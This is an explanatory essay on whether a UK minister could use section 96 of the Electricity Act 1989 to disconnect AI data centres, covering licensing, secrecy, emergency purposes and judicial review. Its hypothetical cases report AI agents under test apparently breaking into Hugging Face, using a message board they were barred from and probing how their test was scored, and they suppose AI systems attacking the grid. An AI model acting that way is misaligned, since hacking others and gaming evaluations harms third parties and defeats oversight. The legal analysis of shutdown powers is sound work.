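# Electricity Act directions and AI computing in Britain

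## Electricity licences, ministers and data centres in Great Britain

Under section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989*, the Secretary of State can direct an electricity company to do, or not to do, a particular thing. In practice, this is the energy secretary, who heads the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings that house thousands of computers, and the chips need electricity. This raises the questions of whether a minister could use electricity law to stop AI computing in Britain, and whether it would matter if one did.

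The UK Parliament passed the Electricity Act in July 1989 as part of the break-up of the state electricity industry. The Electricity Boards' property went to companies that the Secretary of State nominated, and the Boards then closed. Nobody was planning for AI data centres at the time, so using the Act against them would put its powers to a new purpose.

Some MPs want a more direct power. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers take powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI reproduces the wording in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, and Computer Weekly covered the proposal in *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The proposal does not settle whether the Electricity Act 1989 already gives ministers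 enough power to do this, because its backers may think that Act too weak or may never have considered it.

### Who does what on the grid

A different kind of company handles each stage of getting electricity to customers. Generators produce it at sites such as gas plants, nuclear stations and wind farms. High-voltage lines then carry it across the country, a stage called transmission. Three companies own those lines: National Grid Electricity Transmission, SP Energy Networks and Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission. At substations the electricity passes to one of fourteen distribution network operators, which own the local networks, lower the voltage and feed homes and businesses, according to NESO's *Who we are*. "Network operator" covers both transmission and distribution companies. Suppliers, which do not own the wires, sell the electricity to customers and bill them.

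The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps electricity generation matched to consumption from second to second, because large amounts of electricity are hard to store. It directs the flow of electricity over lines that the three transmission companies own. It can pay a generator to raise or lower its output when part of the network is congested, and it manages imports and exports through the undersea cables to neighbouring countries. According to the Institute for Government's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)*, the body took its present form in October 2024, after the government bought the system operator from National Grid, a private company, for £630 million.

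The state owns NESO, and the Secretary of State holds its shares. NESO says the government has no operational control over it and that it has its own board and independent directors. To make NESO act against a particular customer, for example by cutting off a site, a minister would need a legal power to do so, just as with a private company.

Ofgem, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, regulates all of these companies. The Act refers to it by the name of its governing body, the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority. Ofgem also oversees NESO, whose first task, according to Ofgem's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)*, is to make sure there is enough supply to meet demand.

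### Licences and exemptions

The Act controls the industry mainly by requiring permission to take part in it. Under section 4, it is an offence to generate electricity to supply premises, take part in its transmission, distribute it or supply it without a licence. The same applies to running a cable to another country or the communications service for smart meters. The penalty is a fine. In England and Wales, only the Secretary of State, the regulator or someone acting for them can prosecute.

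Ofgem grants the licences, and each activity has its own. In the version of section 6 that Thomson Reuters printed in 2026, the list includes generation, transmission, distribution and supply licences, and a separate licence for the system operator, which only the Secretary of State could grant the first time. No one may hold a distribution licence together with a generation or supply licence. The company that sells electricity to a data centre on a local network is therefore a separate legal person from the company whose switches connect it to the grid, and a minister who wants to cut off its power has to direct the right one.

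Some people can lawfully carry on licensable activities without a licence, because section 5 of the *Electricity Act 1989* allows the Secretary of State to exempt a person or class of persons by order. The main order dates from 2001. The government's guidance, *Electricity licence exemptions*, leaves operators to work out for themselves whether they fit one of the order's classes, so a firm can be exempt without applying. The Secretary of State can also exempt individual new power stations above 50 megawatts that fit no class. Exempt persons matter here because some of them generate or supply electricity on or near the sites that use it.

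The licensing regime normally favours keeping customers connected. When ministers and Ofgem carry out their functions under Part I of the Act, which contains the licensing rules, their principal objective under section 3A is to protect the interests of consumers, including their interest in a secure supply. They must also have regard to the need to meet all reasonable demands for electricity, and that wording does not distinguish a data centre's demand from a factory's. However, the section 3A duties by their terms apply to functions under Part I, and the power to give directions is in section 96, which is outside Part I. On the face of the text, then, a minister giving a direction does not start from the same objective.

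### The data centre as a customer

A data centre is normally a customer. It takes electricity from a distribution network or, if it is very large, directly from the transmission system, and uses it to run and cool computers. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) counts data centres among "large-scale demand customers", where "demand" means consumption. Section 4 does not require a licence for consuming electricity, so the operator of an ordinary data centre, however large, does not need one.

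A section 96 direction can go only to licence holders and to people with an exemption to generate or supply. If a minister wanted to stop the computing at a data centre on a local network, the minister would direct the distribution network operator to disconnect the site. The company that owns the data centre would receive no order. It would lose its grid supply, but it could start any diesel generators it had without breaching the direction.

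If a data centre takes electricity directly from a neighbouring power station, or its owner generates electricity on the premises and sells the surplus, someone on or near the site may need a licence or an exemption.

### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

The *Electricity Act 1989* governs the licensed industry in England, Wales and Scotland. Section 113 lists the few provisions that extend to Northern Ireland. They include sections 91 to 95 and section 100 but not section 96, so an energy secretary in London could not use section 96 to reach a data centre in Belfast. Northern Ireland has a parallel regime in *The Electricity (Northern Ireland) Order 1992*. Article 8 of the Order creates much the same offence of acting without permission, but a Northern Ireland department grants the exemptions and a separate regulator, the Northern Ireland Authority for Utility Regulation, grants the licences.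 The Order also licenses the operation of the single wholesale electricity market, which is not on the British list of licensed activities. "Britain" below means Great Britain.

### Power, capacity and what the chips are doing

A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Peak electricity demand on 11 February 2026 was 45 GW, according to Computer Weekly. London has about 1 GW of data centre capacity in operation, according to New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026). The data centre projects in the queue for a grid connection range from 1 MW to 1,500 MW each, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of Ofgem's figures. At full power, a site of 1,500 MW would use one-thirtieth of the February peak.

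Figures for data centre power mislead unless the reader knows what they measure. Contracted capacity is what a network operator has agreed to provide, possibly to a site that has not been built. Connected capacity is the most that an existing connection can carry. Power drawn is the electricity a site is using at a given moment, and it is usually lower because operators leave headroom, fill their halls gradually and do not keep every machine busy. If a data centre with a 100 MW connection were drawing 60 MW, disconnecting it would relieve the grid of 60 MW, or 1,440 megawatt-hours over a full day, rather than the full 100 MW.

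Contracted offers to new customers rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, by Ofgem's count. The June figure is nearly three times what the whole system carried at the February peak. Ofgem fears that a significant number of the projects will never go ahead, so the queue may overstate the data centre load that could be switched off. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) proposed a fee and progress milestones to deter speculative projects.

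Not all data centre power is used for AI. Banks, shops, hospitals and government departments keep records and run services in data centres, often in the same buildings as AI chips and on the same electricity connection. The relevant quantity here is frontier AI compute, meaning the chips on which developers train the most capable AI models or run them for users, measured in numbers of chips or in the megawatts they need.

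A power cut affects training an AI model differently from running one. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical values. In training, chips process large amounts of data and gradually adjust those values. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips, working in step, for weeks or months. If the power fails, the run stops. Engineers can usually resume it from the last saved copy once the power is back, but they lose the time the run was stopped and any work done since that copy was saved.

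Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Each copy of the model needs far fewer chips than its training did, and a developer can keep copies in several countries at once. Cutting off one site therefore removes some capacity, but users may notice only a slower service as their requests go to other sites.

### Five conditions

For a section 96 direction to stop AI computing that matters, all of the following have to be true.

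1. The minister has a permitted purpose. Section 96 is open only for protecting electricity installations (and the smart meter service) or for mitigating an emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies. The government's own plan for long shortages, the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026), starts from the same definition of an emergency. A dangerous AI system that left the grid untouched would be a much harder case.

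2. There is a company that the minister can direct. For a data centre on the public network this is the easiest condition to meet, since a licensed network operator almost always stands between the site and the power stations. It becomes doubtful when the electricity never crosses the public network.

3. Someone can physically cut the site off. A network operator can open a switch, but the same switch may also feed a hospital or a housing estate, and an order that blacks out a district to reach one building has a different price from an order that reaches the building alone.

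4. The site has no other source of power. Data centre operators plan for grid failures, and a site with full diesel tanks or a gas plant of its own can carry on after the network operator has done everything the minister asked.

5. The computing that stops is in Britain and is important enough to matter. If a developer trains its best models in the United States and serves British users from there, a British disconnection leaves the models and most of their users where they were.

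Failure of any one of these conditions is enough to defeat the purpose, though some failures are partial. A site with two days' fuel, for example, gains only two days. The conditions also change at different speeds. The permitted purposes and the list of people a minister can direct stay the same until Parliament amends the Act. Switches and generators differ from site to site, and an operator can add a generator much faster than Parliament can pass a statute. The amount of AI computing in Britain depends on what developers build, and several very large projects are waiting for connections.

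The sections below take the conditions in this order, beginning with what a direction is and how a minister gives one.

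## What a section 96 direction is and how one is given

Section 96 is a miscellaneous provision near the end of the *Electricity Act 1989*, and its seven subsections fit on one page. The annotated Act records only one change to the section's wording, in September 2012, when an order added the smart meter communication service to subsections 1 and 6. The current text shows no later change.

The UK Government's *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026), published in draft, would license firms that signal smart appliances to use more or less electricity, and would add that activity to section 96. According to the UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), applications are due to open in March 2027 and the licence will become compulsory in March 2028, subject to Parliament. The change would not bring ordinary data centre operators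 within section 96.

### General and particular directions

Under subsection 1, the Secretary of State can give a company "directions of a general character", such as an instruction that every distribution network operator hold spare transformers. Under subsection 2, the Secretary of State can require a company to do, or not to do, "a particular thing specified in the direction", such as opening, by six o'clock, the switches that feed one site. A minister who wanted to cut off a named data centre would therefore use subsection 2.

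"Particular" describes the action the company must take, and that action can affect many people. In its *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (ESEC), the UK Government envisages directing every affected network operator to carry out rota disconnections, which are planned power cuts that rotate among groups of customers. The code describes this power in the terms of subsection 2, although such a direction could cut off power to millions of homes in turn.

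Both subsections allow directions for the same two purposes, and under both the direction must appear to the Secretary of State to be "requisite or expedient" for the purpose. Because "expedient" is enough, the minister does not have to show that nothing else would work. The minister makes this judgement, but a court can review it.

### Consultation and signature

The minister must consult the company before giving it either type of direction. Section 96 does not require the minister to consult anyone else, including Ofgem, the data centre's owner and the owner's customers, even if the direction would cut off the owner's electricity or the customers' computing.

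Section 96 has no exception for urgent cases and no minimum period for consultation. Courts generally expect a minister to consult while the decision is still open and to give the other side enough information to reply usefully. In a fast-moving emergency a telephone call might be enough, but a minister who did not consult at all would risk a court quashing the direction. The company cannot veto the decision, but it can tell the minister things the department may not know, such as which other customers share the data centre's circuits and how long it would take to switch them to another route.

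Under section 107 of the *Electricity Act 1989*, a direction must be in writing, and the minister can normally vary or revoke it. Section 96 sets no expiry date, so a direction without an end date stays in force until the minister revokes it.

The UK Government describes giving a direction as "an administrative act". The minister decides and signs a document, and neither House of Parliament votes on it. The Act requires a statutory instrument, the usual form of secondary legislation, for most regulations and orders, but not for directions. By contrast, the government needs an Order in Council, a formal order that the King makes on ministers' advice, before it can make full use of the Energy Act 1976, the other main source of emergency powers over electricity.

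### Which duties give way

Under subsection 3, a company must carry out a section 96 direction "notwithstanding any other duty imposed on him by or under this Act". These duties include a distribution company's duty to connect premises when their owner asks, which the Act itself imposes, and the conditions in a company's licence, which are imposed under the Act.

In the UK Government's view, a licence holder need not comply with its other obligations under the Act, including licence conditions, to the extent that they conflict with the direction. A network operator directed to disconnect one data centre would still owe its usual duties to its other customers.

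The override in subsection 3 probably also covers the Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002, because ministers made them under the Act. ESEC treats rota disconnections as a permitted interruption under regulation 29. Cutting off a single data centre would not be a rota disconnection, so a network operator might have to rely on the override instead of regulation 29.

A data centre usually has a connection agreement with its network operator and a supply contract with its supplier, and the duties in those contracts are not imposed "by or under" the Act. When an Order in Council is in force under the Energy Act 1976, the Secretary of State can authorise companies to supply less than their contracts require. Section 96 contains no such provision. If the data centre's owner sued, the network operator would reply that it had a legal duty to obey the direction, and that contract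 law does not normally make a company pay for refusing to act unlawfully. The contract might also excuse it for events outside its control. These are probably good defences, but the operator would still have to establish them.

A direction also leaves duties under other statutes in force. For example, a direction could require a network operator to open a switch while the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 required it not to, because opening the switch would put people in danger. Section 96 has no rule for resolving that conflict, so the minister would need to word the direction to avoid it, for instance by allowing time to move other customers to a different circuit. Subsection 3 releases only the company from duties, so the minister remains bound by the Human Rights Act 1998 and the rest of public law.

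### Parliament and secrecy

Subsection 4 requires the Secretary of State to lay a copy of every direction before each House of Parliament but sets no deadline. Laying a document means formally presenting it, and MPs do not have to approve it.

The minister can withhold a direction if they think disclosure would be against the interests of national security or "the commercial interests of any person". News that the government had cut off a data centre would probably damage its owner and the companies renting computers there, so a minister could find a commercial reason to withhold almost any direction to cut off a data centre. Section 96 does not require the minister to tell Parliament that an unpublished direction exists.

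Under subsection 5, the minister can bar a person from disclosing something done under section 96 by notifying them that disclosure would harm national security or someone else's commercial interests. No other law can then require that person to disclose it, which would appear to rule out disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The bar applies to "anything done by virtue of this section", so it can cover the consultation and the disconnection as well as the direction itself.

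The ban on disclosure can also apply to people who don't hold a licence. If the minister notified both the network operator and a data centre's owner, neither could tell the owner's customers why the power was cut. The customers would still know about the cut, because their services would stop or move elsewhere.

### How the duty is enforced

Section 107 requires anyone who receives a direction under the Act to give effect to it. Neither section 107 nor section 96 makes it an offence to disobey a direction or sets a penalty for doing so.

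Ofgem's usual enforcement powers do not clearly cover breaches of section 96 directions. Ofgem can make orders and impose fines when companies breach their licences or certain statutory duties, which the Act calls "relevant requirements". Schedule 6A lists those duties for each type of company, and sections 96 and 107 are not on the list. Ofgem could still act if a company's licence separately required the company to obey section 96 directions.

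Otherwise the minister would probably have to ask a court to order the company to comply. Judges can hear urgent applications within hours, and a company that defied the court's order would be in contempt and could face a heavy fine. The lack of a specific offence would matter most if a company believed the direction was unlawful, because it could refuse and argue its case in court without committing a crime under section 96. A power station operator that refuses a direction about fuel, by contrast, risks prosecution.

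### Fuel stocks and power stations

Ministers can give those fuel directions under sections 34 and 35 of the Act to manage a shortage of fuel for power stations. The UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* (2019) sets out how the directions work. Under section 34, the Secretary of State can tell the operator of a power station of at least 10 MW what stocks of fuel to keep, how to use them and how to run the station. The power applies whether or not the operator holds a licence, but it does not cover stations that burn waste or manufactured gases.

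Under section 35, the Secretary of State can direct transmission licence holders to provide information and advice. While certain section 34 directions are in force, the Secretary of State can also tell them how to carry on their licensed activities or what objectives to pursue. Disobeying a direction under either section without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the fine is unlimited on conviction on indictment.

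These powers would be a poor way to disconnect a data centre. Neither section allows the minister to direct a distribution network operator. Section 34 could apply to a large gas plant beside a data centre, even if the plant had no licence. But the minister's orders would cover fuel and generation, and the data centre might still have a grid connection.

Under the *Fuel Security Code*, a company that reasonably thinks a section 34 or 35 direction is inconsistent with its licence must tell the Secretary of State without delay, and the direction "shall be appropriately amended". A section 96 direction, by contrast, overrides the licence condition.

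### Who pays

Section 96 gives no right to compensation, either to the company that receives a direction or to a customer that loses its supply. Under sections 34 and 35, however, a company can recover "Exceptional Costs", the UK Government's term for costs that it would not have incurred without the direction. The company must have incurred them properly and in good faith, after making all reasonable efforts to find a cheaper alternative.

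A generator normally has 60 days after the fuel emergency ends to apply to a panel of the Balancing and Settlement Code, the rulebook for payments between electricity companies. A director must sign a statement of the costs, and the panel can ask for confirmation from the company's auditors. Electricity suppliers then pay the amount the panel allows. Exceptional Costs can include a customer's own costs if the customer's premises count as a separate unit in the settlement system.

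None of this applies to section 96, because the definition covers only directions under sections 34 and 35. A data centre owner who lost money after a section 96 direction could sue for breach of contract, subject to the defences above, or argue that the minister had interfered with its property in breach of the Human Rights Act 1998. Neither claim would be certain to succeed, and the owner could bring one only after the loss. The government could also pay compensation voluntarily.

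### Whether ministers have used section 96

A limited search of documents laid before Parliament and of freedom of information requests found no section 96 direction. In ESEC, the UK Government says a minister may consider using the power case by case, but gives no example of its use. By contrast, standing directions on fuel stocks under the fuel powers have been in force since 31 March 1990, according to the UK Government.

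The absence of a published direction is good evidence that no minister has used section 96 to impose rota disconnections, because the public would have noticed them. It is much weaker evidence about less visible orders, such as an instruction to guard a substation or replace equipment, because a minister could withhold such a direction from Parliament and prevent the company from mentioning it.

Ministers kept directions under a similar law secret for years. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 had almost the same structure as section 96, with general and particular directions, a duty to consult, an exception to the duty to lay directions before Parliament, and a ban on disclosure. Successive governments used it to obtain communications data in bulk for the intelligence agencies. Theresa May, then home secretary, publicly acknowledged this in November 2015. Secrecy provisions like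 these can therefore hide a practice for years, but this is not evidence that ministers have used section 96.

### A direction naming one data centre

Suppose that a data centre takes all its grid electricity from one distribution network operator. Assuming that the minister had a permitted purpose, the central instruction could be short:

> Under section 96(2) of the Electricity Act 1989, and having consulted you, I direct you to disconnect, by 18:00 today, every circuit through which your network supplies the premises named below, and not to reconnect them until I revoke this direction in writing.

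The direction should identify the premises by address and by connection points, because large data centres often have more than one circuit and cutting only one might have no effect. It should also ban reconnection, because the network operator might otherwise restore the supply to meet its ordinary duties. Section 96 does not expressly require the direction to state its purpose, but it should, because a record made at the time would make the minister's decision easier to defend. To keep the direction secret, the minister would also need to give the operator a notice under subsection 5.

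"Stop supplying AI computing" would be a poor instruction because the operator could not tell whether it had complied. It can see how much electricity a site takes, but not which computers are running AI models.

The method of delivery could affect when a direction takes effect. Section 109 of the Act allows electronic service of documents only on a recipient that has agreed to it, and treats the documents as served on the next working day. If that rule applied to directions, one emailed on a Friday evening would take legal effect on Monday. An official could avoid the delay by handing the document to the company secretary or leaving it at the registered office.

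Other sites would need more than one direction. If a data centre took electricity directly from the transmission system, the minister would probably direct both the company that owned the lines and NESO, after consulting each. If a neighbouring power station also supplied the site, the minister would have to direct its operator separately, provided the operator held a licence or a suitable exemption.

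The minister could not use the network operator to take control of the building. Subsection 2 does not expressly limit "a particular thing" to the company's licensed business, but subsection 3 only releases the company from its own duties under the Act. It gives the company no new rights over anyone else's property. The operator could open its own switches, but a section 96 direction would not entitle its engineers to enter the data centre and turn off the diesel generators.

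## The emergencies that justify a direction

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* allows directions only for "preserving the security of buildings or installations" that companies use to generate, transmit or supply electricity, or for "mitigating the effects of any civil emergency which may occur". A direction to disconnect a data centre is unlawful if it serves neither purpose, however dangerous the AI system inside is.

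### Protecting electricity installations

The first purpose covers power stations, substations, overhead lines, control rooms and the installations of the smart meter communication service. Its wording does not mention distribution. In 1989 the same regional companies distributed and sold electricity, and Parliament did not change section 96 when it separated the two activities in the Utilities Act 2000. A local substation still qualifies because the wording extends to installations used "for purposes connected with" supply.

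This purpose does not depend on an emergency, so a minister could direct a company to guard a substation that nobody had yet threatened. The Act does not define "security", but the word ordinarily means protection from intruders and deliberate damage. It should include protection from hackers, who can open a circuit breaker without entering the building.

Consuming electricity does not make a data centre an electricity installation. Its standby generators arguably count as one, since they are there to generate electricity. But the minister could then act only to protect the generators, which would not help if the aim were to have them switched off.

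### What counts as a civil emergency

Subsection 7 defines a civil emergency as "any natural disaster or other emergency" that, in the Secretary of State's opinion, "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies". It sets no minimum scale, so a threat to one town's supply could be enough.

The cause of an emergency can lie outside the electricity industry. An older UK Government plan for gas and electricity emergencies lists strikes, the commercial failure of a large energy company and a flu pandemic among the events that could trigger a response, if they are likely to affect supplies or the industry's workforce. But the emergency must cause the disruption, so a minister could not disconnect a data centre and then rely on its loss of supply as the disruption.

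It is less clear whether "mitigating the effects" of an emergency includes preventing it, but it probably does. Stopping an attack early reduces the harm it does, and a court would be reluctant to hold that a minister must wait for a blackout before acting. The UK Government also reads the power this way in ESEC, the plan for long shortages, which allows early action when a problem "is looming". On a strict reading, the minister could prepare for a blackout but not remove its cause, because an emergency that never happens has no effects.

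### Statutes that do mention national security

Section 96 mentions national security twice, both times as a reason for keeping a direction secret. Neither subsection makes it a reason for giving one, so section 96 is not a general national-security power.

Parliament worded section 94 of the *Telecommunications Act 1984* differently, letting ministers give directions to telephone companies "in the interests of national security" or of relations with a foreign government. The section originally shared section 96's "requisite or expedient" test, but a 2003 amendment replaced that phrase with "necessary", according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016). Section 96 still has the looser test. Parliament repealed section 94 with effect from 22 February 2019, according to a later judgment of the tribunal.

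Section 208 of the *Water Industry Act 1991*, which is still in force, lets ministers direct water companies in England and Wales either in the interests of national security or to mitigate a civil emergency. Its definition of a civil emergency is wider than the one for electricity. It includes an emergency that destroys or damages life or property, even if water keeps flowing, provided it seriously affects all the inhabitants of an area or a substantial number of them. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergencies* describes a general direction that ministers made under this power in 2022 and amended in 2024, which requires companies to be able to maintain water and sewerage services.

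Unlike section 96, which covers civil emergencies but not national security, Article 294 of Northern Ireland's water legislation, *Directions in the interests of national security*, allows directions only for national security.

Because of these differences, if an AI system in an English data centre threatened national security but not the electricity supply, a minister would have a ground for directing the company that supplies the site's cooling water but not, under section 96, the company that supplies its power.

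In 2023, DESNZ's *Future System Operator Second Policy Consultation and Update* said that government had "limited ability to provide direction on national security issues in the energy system" and that existing emergency powers could not necessarily be used before an emergency had taken place. The consultation did not name section 96, and its description of powers for an "imminent severe risk to life" does not fit the section's wording. Still, DESNZ would probably not have described the government's ability as limited if it believed that section 96 already gave ministers a general national-security power.

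DESNZ responded with a new power over NESO alone, set out in condition B4 of Ofgem's *Annex A Electricity System Operator Licence* (2024). The Secretary of State can direct NESO when a national-security risk may harm the energy system or "the continuity of essential services", and when a direction is in the interest of national security. Essential services would plausibly include hospitals and banks.

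However, it is uncertain whether Condition B4 could be used to cut off a data centre. DESNZ gave the example of telling NESO not to sign a contract with a risky supplier, and said NESO would have to act only where this was within its power and control. NESO does not own the switches that would disconnect a data centre. The condition releases NESO from conflicting duties in its own licences, but it does not release a network operator from its duties to customers.

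The six cases below test section 96. Each assumes that any AI system involved runs in a data centre in Great Britain, and that a network operator could disconnect the site.

### An AI system attacks the grid

If an AI system broke into a network operator's control system and started opening circuit breakers, the minister could rely on both purposes. The control system is part of an electricity installation, so the first intrusion would threaten the installation's security before anyone lost power. Once the attack threatened supplies, it would also be a civil emergency.

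The data centre's owner would probably dispute the evidence. Hackers often work through other people's computers, so the site might be only a relay, or the AI system might have copies elsewhere. In either case, disconnecting the site would harm its customers without stopping the attack. NESO might also warn that suddenly losing a very large customer would disturb a grid already under strain.

These objections concern facts and method. If the intelligence were reasonable and the minister had asked NESO about the timing, a court would probably uphold the direction even if the minister turned out to be wrong about the source.

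### An AI system attacks hospitals or banks

An attack that shut down hospital computers across England would not be a civil emergency under section 96 if the electricity stayed on, even though it could kill people and would be an emergency in the ordinary sense. It would still almost certainly be a national-security matter.

To use section 96, the minister would need to link the emergency to electricity supplies. This is easier for banks than for hospitals, because generators have to buy fuel and suppliers have to pay generators. If payments stopped for long enough, companies could fail and power stations could run short of gas. For hospitals, the minister might argue that the same AI system would probably attack energy companies next. That could be a good argument if investigators had found the system probing a network operator's computers, but it would be a poor one if it rested only on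 the system's general ability.

The Electricity Supply Emergency Code lists some hospitals and financial services as Protected Sites, which keep their supply during rota disconnections. It treats them as customers who need electricity, and nothing in it suggests that an attack on them would itself be an electricity emergency. Without evidence that such an attack threatened electricity supplies, a section 96 direction would probably fail.

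### AI agents escape from a test

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that agents the American company was testing for hacking ability had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

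If something similar began in a British data centre, a minister might say that nobody could predict where the agents would go next. Agents that can break into one well-defended company might also be able to break into a network operator, and by the time there was proof, it could be too late to act.

The facts of the July breach would not support that argument well. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, which gave them no obvious reason to interfere with electricity. OpenAI could also stop its own agents without anyone cutting power to a building. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A direction on that date would have needed a reason to expect a new attack that would reach the grid.

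A minister would have a much stronger case for a direction if the agents were still active and investigators had found them inside an energy company's systems or holding its passwords.

### Data centres worsen a winter shortage

A long electricity shortage is the clearest example of a civil emergency, and the UK Government wrote ESEC for that situation. It is less clear whether the minister could single out data centres.

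There is a reasonable case for cutting off a large site, because doing so could spare thousands of homes and AI training can often wait. Data Centre Review's *Ofgem considers data centre curtailment during grid stress* (2026) suggests that training may be better suited to flexible operation than cloud services, which must always be available. A minister could therefore distinguish between a site used for training and one that hosts a hospital's records.

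But the saving might be small. Data centres account for about 2% of UK electricity demand, according to CMS's *Grid crunch AI data centres and the housing squeeze*. ESEC divides customers who can be disconnected into 18 groups, called load blocks, each with roughly 5% of demand on its network. Disconnecting every data centre would save less than disconnecting half of one load block on every network. The share could grow, since CMS reports a grid operator forecast that data centre demand could rise as much as six-fold by 2050.

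Fairness is another objection. ESEC aims to share electricity equally among unprotected customers, as far as reasonably practicable. A data centre's owner could say it had relied on that policy, and the minister would need a good reason to depart from it. Some data centres are also eligible for protection because essential services depend on them.

A direction that included data centres in the normal rota would almost certainly be lawful. One that cut off large training sites first could be lawful if NESO advised that it would help. It would be unlawful if the shortage was only an excuse to stop the training.

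### Sabotage at a substation that feeds a data centre

If someone set fire to a substation because it supplied an AI data centre, the minister could use the first purpose without showing that anyone was likely to lose power. The minister could direct the network operator to post guards, change access codes or move customers to another circuit. Damage to a substation can also disrupt other industries. In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport, although investigators did not find sabotage. The energy minister called the disruption "unacceptable", according to Infrastructure Intelligence's *New Energy Resilience Strategy to safeguard critical infrastructure*.

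Disconnecting the data centre is harder to justify, except briefly for repairs. It might be necessary for a few hours or days to make the equipment safe for engineers or to reduce the load on a damaged transformer. The minister might also argue that the site was attracting the attacks, so keeping it disconnected would protect the substation. That would fit the Act's wording, as a measure to preserve an installation's security. But an indefinite disconnection would look like a decision about AI rather than security. It would also punish the victim and give the saboteurs what they wanted, and the minister would have to explain why guards were not enough.

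### Pausing a training run as a precaution

In this case nothing has gone wrong. Ministers fear that a model will be dangerous once it is trained, the developer refuses to stop training it, and officials suggest cutting off the power.

The minister could point out that section 96 covers emergencies that "may occur", and that it leaves the likelihood of disruption to the minister's opinion. If government testers had found that an earlier version of the model could take over substation controls, a more capable version might be able to black out a region. It might be easiest to deal with that danger before that version exists.

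For a model to cause an electricity emergency, its training would have to succeed, it would have to escape or fall into the wrong hands, and it would have to attack the grid successfully. There would be no emergency yet when the minister gave the direction, and the owner would say that the minister was regulating AI through the electricity system. Most reasons for pausing a training run, such as the risk of biological weapons or of losing control of the model, also have little to do with electricity. The MPs' proposed shutdown power would instead be based on catastrophic risks to life, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly.

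This is the weakest of the six cases. A general fear about advanced AI would not justify a direction, and even with good evidence about the grid, the minister's decision would be open to legal challenge if other concerns had motivated it.

### Challenging a direction in court

The data centre's owner or the network operator could seek judicial review in the High Court, or in the Court of Session in Scotland. The judges would decide whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether they would have made the same decision.

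The main risk for the minister is the rule against using a power for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they were paid for milk. The minister could send their complaint to a committee of investigation but refused, partly because he would then have been under pressure to act on its findings. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him, holding that ministers must use a discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that confers it, and that courts decide what those are by reading the Act.

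Section 96 is for keeping installations secure and limiting electricity emergencies. A minister who used it to enforce an AI policy, even a good one, would therefore be in the same position as the minister in Padfield.

Mixed motives can also make a direction unlawful. In *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council* (1986), the authority paid for a publicity campaign about government spending limits. The law allowed it to inform the public but not to try to win them over, and it wanted to do both. The High Court found the decision unlawful because the second aim had materially influenced it. A section 96 direction could fail in the same way if emails showed that officials wanted to stop a training run and then looked for an electricity reason.

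The minister must also make proper inquiries. *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976) concerned a similar power. The education secretary could direct a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably, and he directed Tameside to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected leaders had dropped. The House of Lords found that he had no proper basis for being satisfied. It held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

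Before cutting off a data centre, the minister would need to ask whether the AI system was running there, how it could affect electricity supplies and whether disconnection would help. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the time available. A few phone calls might be enough during an attack on the grid, but not for a training run that officials had worried about for months.

Judges are more cautious about second-guessing a minister on security. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords held that the home secretary could act as a precaution, and could treat a man as a danger to national security on an overall assessment of the risk, without proving each past act to a high standard. In *R (Lord Carlile of Berriew) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on an Iranian dissident entering Britain, giving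 weight to the government's prediction of how Iran would react. In *R (Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021), the same court criticised the Court of Appeal for substituting its own view of the security risk for the home secretary's.

This deference has limits. After the attacks of September 2001, the government detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, on the basis that a public emergency threatened the life of the nation. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), most of the judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency but still ruled that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory.

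Courts defer to ministers on the facts and the risk, but not on the meaning of the Act. A court would give a minister a lot of room to judge whether hackers were likely to cause a blackout, but it would decide for itself whether an attack on hospitals that leaves the power on can be a civil emergency.

The government would probably cite the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2016 that ministers could use section 94 of the Telecommunications Act to collect communications data in bulk. The tribunal rejected an argument that newer surveillance legislation had displaced the older power, in a passage reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies. By analogy, section 96 would probably remain available even where another emergency power covered the same ground. The ruling is less useful for deciding which purposes justify a section 96 direction,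 because section 94 expressly allowed directions for national security. The tribunal also found that the bulk collection had breached the right to private life while the government kept it secret.

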